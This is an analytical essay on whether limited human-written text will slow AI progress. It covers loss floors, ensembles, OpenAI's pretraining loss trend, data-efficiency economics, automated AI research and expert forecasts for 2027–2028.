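The losses of the Pythia and OLMo models followed this curve closely, and the scores in some of their attention heads grew at the predicted rate. A model trained in a way that bypassed the softmax at the output still showed the slow growth in its attention heads, so the output layer can't be the only cause.

If Liu and colleagues are right, the familiar exponent reflects slow training more than a lack of information. In ordinary pretraining, every step uses fresh text, so training time and data grow together and a learning curve can't separate their effects. Training on repeated text can. Chai and Xiong found that a second pass helps nearly as much as new text, which suggests that one pass leaves much of the information unused. Liu and colleagues suggest that a design that depends less on concentrating attention might learn faster. They also consider the opposite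 possibility, that intelligence requires picking a few relevant items from many, which would make the slow rate unavoidable.

Barkeshli and colleagues show that a model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data does not. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by stepping from point to point at random, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. In these sequences, correlations between steps fade exponentially with distance, and no point is much more common than the others. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

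The best method for this task is easy to identify because the next step depends only on the current point. A program that counts how often each step occurs has an excess loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1. Doubling the data therefore halves the program's excess loss, compared with a drop of about 40% on the transformers' fitted curve. The counting program has the right assumption about the source built in, while the transformer has to learn it from the data. At least in this task, the rate at which excess loss fell did not depend on the data alone.

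The team then made the sequences more like language, moving from text that copies only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs to text written by small transformers, and finally to real web pages. As the text became more complex, the exponent for model size fell from about 1 to about 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Under Cagnetta's theory, the data exponent should change with the statistics of the text. The two sets of experiments used different ranges and fitting methods, so they don't resolve this disagreement. But a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence that the data have imposed a limit.

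### Testing a claim of saturation

A loss curve that levels off shows only that one training recipe has stopped improving. The lowest possible loss on a dataset is no higher than the best loss anyone has achieved on it, and a better method can reduce that upper bound. When Kim and colleagues averaged several models, the loss fell below 3.43, the asymptote for a single model, so 3.43 was not the lowest loss the data allowed.

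Ravanbakhsh and colleagues turn this test into a measurement. For a group of models trained separately, the average reducible loss splits into two parts:

(average loss − E) = (average loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

Calculating the difference between the models' average loss and the loss of their ensemble doesn't require an estimate of the entropy. If the difference is positive, the training data allowed a lower loss than the models reached individually. Three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds averaged 0.644 bits per byte on recent web text, and their ensemble reached 0.628.

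This difference shrinks as models grow, but the reducible loss shrinks faster. The team estimates that a very large ensemble of these models would remove about 14% of their reducible loss. For trillion-parameter models, the projections for five families range from 17% to 33% and depend heavily on the assumed floor. An ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share, such as those built into a common architecture, so the loss it reaches may be well above the limit for the data.

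Ensembles use extra compute, however, so their results are weaker evidence about saturation in the strict sense. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a larger single model usually beat an ensemble trained with the same total compute, though they expect ensembles to overtake it at larger scales if the trends continue. Sharing part of the training among an ensemble's models saves compute but loses much of the benefit. They estimate from their fit that models that separate halfway through training keep only 37% of the gain from models trained independently.

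A strict test of saturation has to hold both data and compute constant. Slowrun's one-hour track does this, and its entrants improved the results quickly, which shows that the early entries were far from saturation. The test must also cover several scales, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If many groups tried very different designs at several scales and the best loss stopped falling, that would be good evidence of saturation but not proof, since an idea that nobody had tried might still lower the loss.

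### Small gaps in loss, large gaps in ability

A model within a few hundredths of the entropy floor could still have much to learn. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, for example, 20 might be decisive and the rest routine. If the model's probability of choosing each decisive token correctly rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its average loss falls by only 0.002, but its chance of getting all 20 right rises from 12% to 82%. The estimated gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the 512-byte floor is about 60 times larger than that change in loss.

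The remaining loss may well lie in such places. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models grow, the disagreement between them shrinks more slowly on difficult tokens than on easy ones. Henighan and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. After fine-tuning, their larger models were better at recognising objects, even at sizes where the loss from predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. They concluded that much of the meaning may lie in the last few bits.

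*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of data can perform differently on tasks despite having the same validation loss. It proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for each skill. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer one after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on tasks.

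A model with a higher loss can be a better starting point for later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay. The version with the usual setting had a loss of 2.609. Versions with stronger weight decay had higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

Other evidence ties loss more closely to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. Qin and colleagues likewise found that results from several ways of stretching a dataset, at several model sizes, fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. Their models were too small to score well on hard mathematics or programming, so for those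 tasks the researchers measured how well the models predicted the correct answers, not how often they produced them.

Even if loss predicts ability for a fixed dataset, a small change in loss can mean a large change in ability. Models with equal losses would have equal abilities, but a difference of a few thousandths in loss could determine whether a model completes a long task. The exceptions also suggest that the rule is only approximate for very deep models and for models that developers will train further.

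The entropy of human text sets the lowest possible loss on that text, but it does not limit a model's ability. A model at that loss would assign a common arithmetic mistake exactly the probability with which people make it, so reinforcement learning that made the model more accurate than people would raise its loss on human text.

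## What data limits imply for forecasts of AI progress

Many people infer from the shortage of text that AI progress will slow. The inference needs four premises:

1. Developers will soon have used nearly all the good public text.
2. Repeated text, synthetic text and purchased data are poor substitutes for fresh text.
3. Models get their important abilities mainly from pretraining on more text.
4. Researchers will not find more data-efficient methods fast enough to make up for the shortage.

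If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Few forecasters dispute that text is getting scarce, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that a single training run will use the whole stock in 2028. Forecasters disagree about substitutes, how much pretraining matters and, most of all, what research can achieve.

### Where forecasters reject the inference

The panel of experts that assesses the state of AI every five years for the Stanford AI100 study comes closest to accepting that data limits will slow progress. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's view that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for leading models costs too much. But the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase, so it predicts a change in the source of progress, which is a weaker claim than predicting a slowdown.

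People outside the companies can't easily judge whether substitutes are good enough. Patel and Han, who attributed most pretraining progress to better data, write that this progress will stall if synthetic data adds little, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. They have no particular reason to expect this and did not test synthetic data themselves.

A developer can make large gains without more text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently driven by reasoning models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,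 cautions that later training still depends on the knowledge gained in pretraining.

Forecasts differ most over future research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and repeatedly improve themselves while the supply of compute and human data stays roughly fixed. Erdil thinks this has a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, and his median date for full automation of work is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects data inefficiency to then "melt away" along with current models' other weaknesses.

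In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now holds a view close to Kokotajlo's. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They forecast slower effects on society for a different reason: people and organisations take time to change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks that can be checked automatically and its abilities on open-ended ones. Their argument does not depend on a shortage of web text, so evidence that developers have overcome the shortage would not weaken most of it.

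### How earlier predictions turned out

The Chinchilla paper made data look like the next constraint. One optimistic forecast from 2022 was that the problem had been neglected and would soon be solved once people worked on it. Under this forecast, nearly every leading model would include some technique for addressing the shortage by the end of 2023, and it was unlikely that anyone in 2025 would see datasets as an obstacle without promising workarounds. The second prediction held up, since by 2025 developers were using synthetic text on a large scale and reinforcement learning let models generate much of their own training data.

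That test was fairly easy to pass because a workaround only had to look promising. The same forecast cited people as proof that it is possible to learn from much less text, but no language model has come close to a child's data efficiency. It is too early to judge the forecast's median date of about 2030 for human-level general AI.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the field had reached peak data and that pretraining as people knew it would end. In November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. Events in 2025 mostly fitted his view, as the largest disclosed datasets stopped growing and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning brought most of the visible gains.

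Models went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, and Patel counts hundreds of other important mathematical results. Because no document contained the answers, these proofs are strong evidence against the idea that a shortage of human text caps what a model can discover. They are weaker evidence about subjects in which attempts can't be checked, because proofs are unusually easy to verify.

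Several forecasters have since moved in the same direction. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. In June 2026 he was still stressing how much data each skill requires. He changed his mind that autumn because of the speed of progress in mathematics, though he did not argue that anyone had solved data efficiency. Erdil's 2025 interview with Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. His median for full automation is now 14 years away, though that may not mean quite the same thing as AGI. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They still expect AI to spread slowly, but now put more weight on the possibility that it will automate AI research.

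### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides the best evidence on whether pretraining itself has stalled. It reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out material from the company's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

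Anyone who had seen these figures in late 2025 could reasonably have agreed with Sutskever, because there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

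There are at least four possible explanations, and they have different implications for the future:

- **Measurement.** The held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. The newer one makes fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction it would have hidden some of the progress made in 2024.
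- **Catching up.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A jump of this kind would not repeat.
- **More code.** A training mix with a larger share of code would lower the loss on a codebase without a matching gain on other text.
- **Faster research.** AI systems may have helped to find better methods, in which case the new rate could continue or rise.

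Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against training compute, which would help distinguish these explanations. Unless the bend is purely an artefact, a company with enormous compute was still improving its base models in 2026, when text was supposed to be scarce. This is evidence against data already being the limit, but it does not rule out data becoming the limit in 2028. Code may also be a favourable case, because programs can generate and test it.

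Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. A model's loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the recent rate and in about three years at the old rate, so this forecast should be testable by the middle of 2027.

### Learning once and using often

Low data efficiency raises the cost of teaching a model a skill, but the developer pays that cost once. If teaching costs F, the model uses the skill n times and each use costs v to run, then

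average cost per use = F/n + v

By the earlier estimates, training on one simulated task costs about $2,600, of which $200 is for the task and $2,400 is for compute. Teaching a skill that takes 1,000 such tasks therefore costs about $2.6 million. A model 100 times as data-efficient would need only ten tasks, which would cost about $26,000. The table shows how much teaching adds to the cost of each use.

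| Number of uses | Skill takes 1,000 tasks | Skill takes 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,600 | $26 |
| 1 million | $2.60 | 2.6 cents |
| 1 billion | 0.26 cents | 0.0026 cents |

Data efficiency hardly matters for a skill used a billion times, but it can determine whether one used a thousand times is worth teaching. If each use saves $10 compared with paying a person, the inefficient model breaks even after 260,000 uses and the efficient one after 2,600. Better data efficiency would therefore do little to the price of common skills, but it would make a great many rarer ones economical to teach.

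*The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same argument about office work. Most of what an accountant or analyst does is common enough for a company to train on in advance, and AI companies' revenue suggests this is worth a great deal. Patel counted software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

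The calculation changes when data are expensive or impossible to collect. Many robot skills would pay for themselves, since millions of households have laundry to fold, for example, but F is very large because someone has to record the movements. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. Simulation can replace some of the recordings if it captures how real objects slip, bend and break.

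Data limits are harder to overcome in biology. If a disease has only 300 known patients, no amount of money will produce data on 10,000, and a trial that measures a drug's effect over two years takes at least that long. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials limit how fast AI can improve medicine, but want researchers to ask whether regulators could redesign the process and whether computer simulations could replace part of it. A simulation depends on earlier measurements, so it will be least reliable for the drugs that differ most from those already tested.

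Learning on the job fails the other half of the calculation because n is small. A new employee learns which client dislikes phone calls and which spreadsheet is wrong. These facts apply to one office, may change within months and are often confidential, so a developer can't pool them across customers. Notes kept in a model's context may be enough for facts, but it is less clear that they can replace the judgement a person develops through practice. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor.

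### Whether automated research could remove the limit

Patel and Kokotajlo both accept that current models learn inefficiently. Their forecasts depend on AI researchers fixing this, and therefore on how much AI already speeds up research and whether it can do research on learning efficiency.

The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on performance, compute and staffing and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies'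 models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

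This is good evidence that a shortage of text was not limiting Anthropic's progress in 2026 on tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks for which models can generate their own training data. METR did not measure whether Anthropic's models had become more data-efficient. A company could double its pace by building training environments faster, even if its models still needed as many examples to learn each skill.

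Patel argues that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. AI companies mostly want changes that work, whether or not anyone understands why. The loss on unseen text gives a quick, objective score. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data in the same way. Data efficiency is just as measurable, so an AI system could enter a contest like Slowrun and try thousands of recipes without human judgement.

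Small experiments can mislead, though, because some methods show their value only at large scale. Forecasters summarise the prospects for a runaway with a number r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of all the research effort so far doubles software efficiency r times. If AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, doubling their efficiency also doubles the effort. In the simplest model, each successive doubling of efficiency then takes

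2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time and progress runs away. With r at 0.8, each takes 19% more time and progress fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI, which also warns that past gains may have relied on growing compute. If so, r would be lower when compute stays fixed.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that crediting researchers with gains from larger runs exaggerates what they could do without more compute, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the result much. This argument relies on a guess about how companies work, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

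A more serious objection concerns the data that automated researchers would need. In a reply to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat, and building the data and environments behind them. Patel answered that public training datasets improved through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers produced without expertise in any other field. That is true of the pretraining datasets he and Han studied, but it doesn't cover the expert work that companies buy for later training.

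Current models also do poorly at the parts of research that are harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success on benchmarks and in actual work. Lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's.

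These results are stronger evidence against full automation in the next few months than against Patel's longer forecast. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A model doesn't have to choose good questions itself to speed up people who can. For example, humans could set data efficiency as the goal and have AI search for methods.

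Even complete success would remove only part of the limit, because no learning algorithm can supply a measurement that nobody has made. Automated researchers could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer, but somebody would still have to run them and wait for cells and patients to respond.

### What would change each forecast

The forecasts differ enough that events in 2027 and 2028 should support some more than others. The table lists observations that should prompt revisions to each forecast.

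| Forecast | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel: scaling is meeting its limits | Loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate as developers enlarge their runs | Much larger runs bring little improvement on fresh text |
| Pachocki: new abilities arrive at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 | Models reach that range and do little that is new | Clear advances outside mathematics and code at that loss |
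| Patel: AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years | At the end of 2028, AI still can't design useful evaluations or publishable studies | AI finds a method that cuts the text needed tenfold, and it works in a large run |
| Kokotajlo: research automated in 2027, then rapid gains in data efficiency | Companies automate most research, but new skills take as many examples as before | Models learn unfamiliar jobs from a few days of experience |
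| Erdil: full automation around 2040 | Progress speeds up for a year or more while compute stays flat | AI-assisted progress slows whenever compute growth does |
| Kapoor and colleagues: a widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks | Training on checkable tasks alone produces research that expert reviewers accept | Scores on checkable tasks rise while reviewers keep rejecting the papers |

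Erdil has also made two predictions for 2027 that bear on data efficiency. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and AI that can control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Beating a game would be the strongest evidence of data efficiency if the model had never seen the game and got only as many hours of play as a person. A win after unlimited practice would show only that the developer had enough compute.

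Developers could settle much of the argument about text limits by publishing, for each new base model, the number of unique human-written tokens in its training set, the compute used and the loss on a shared set of recent documents. If loss keeps falling across several generations while the amount of human text stays the same, developers are getting around the shortage. If loss falls only when they find more human text, the inference that limited text will slow progress will look much stronger than it does at the end of 2026.
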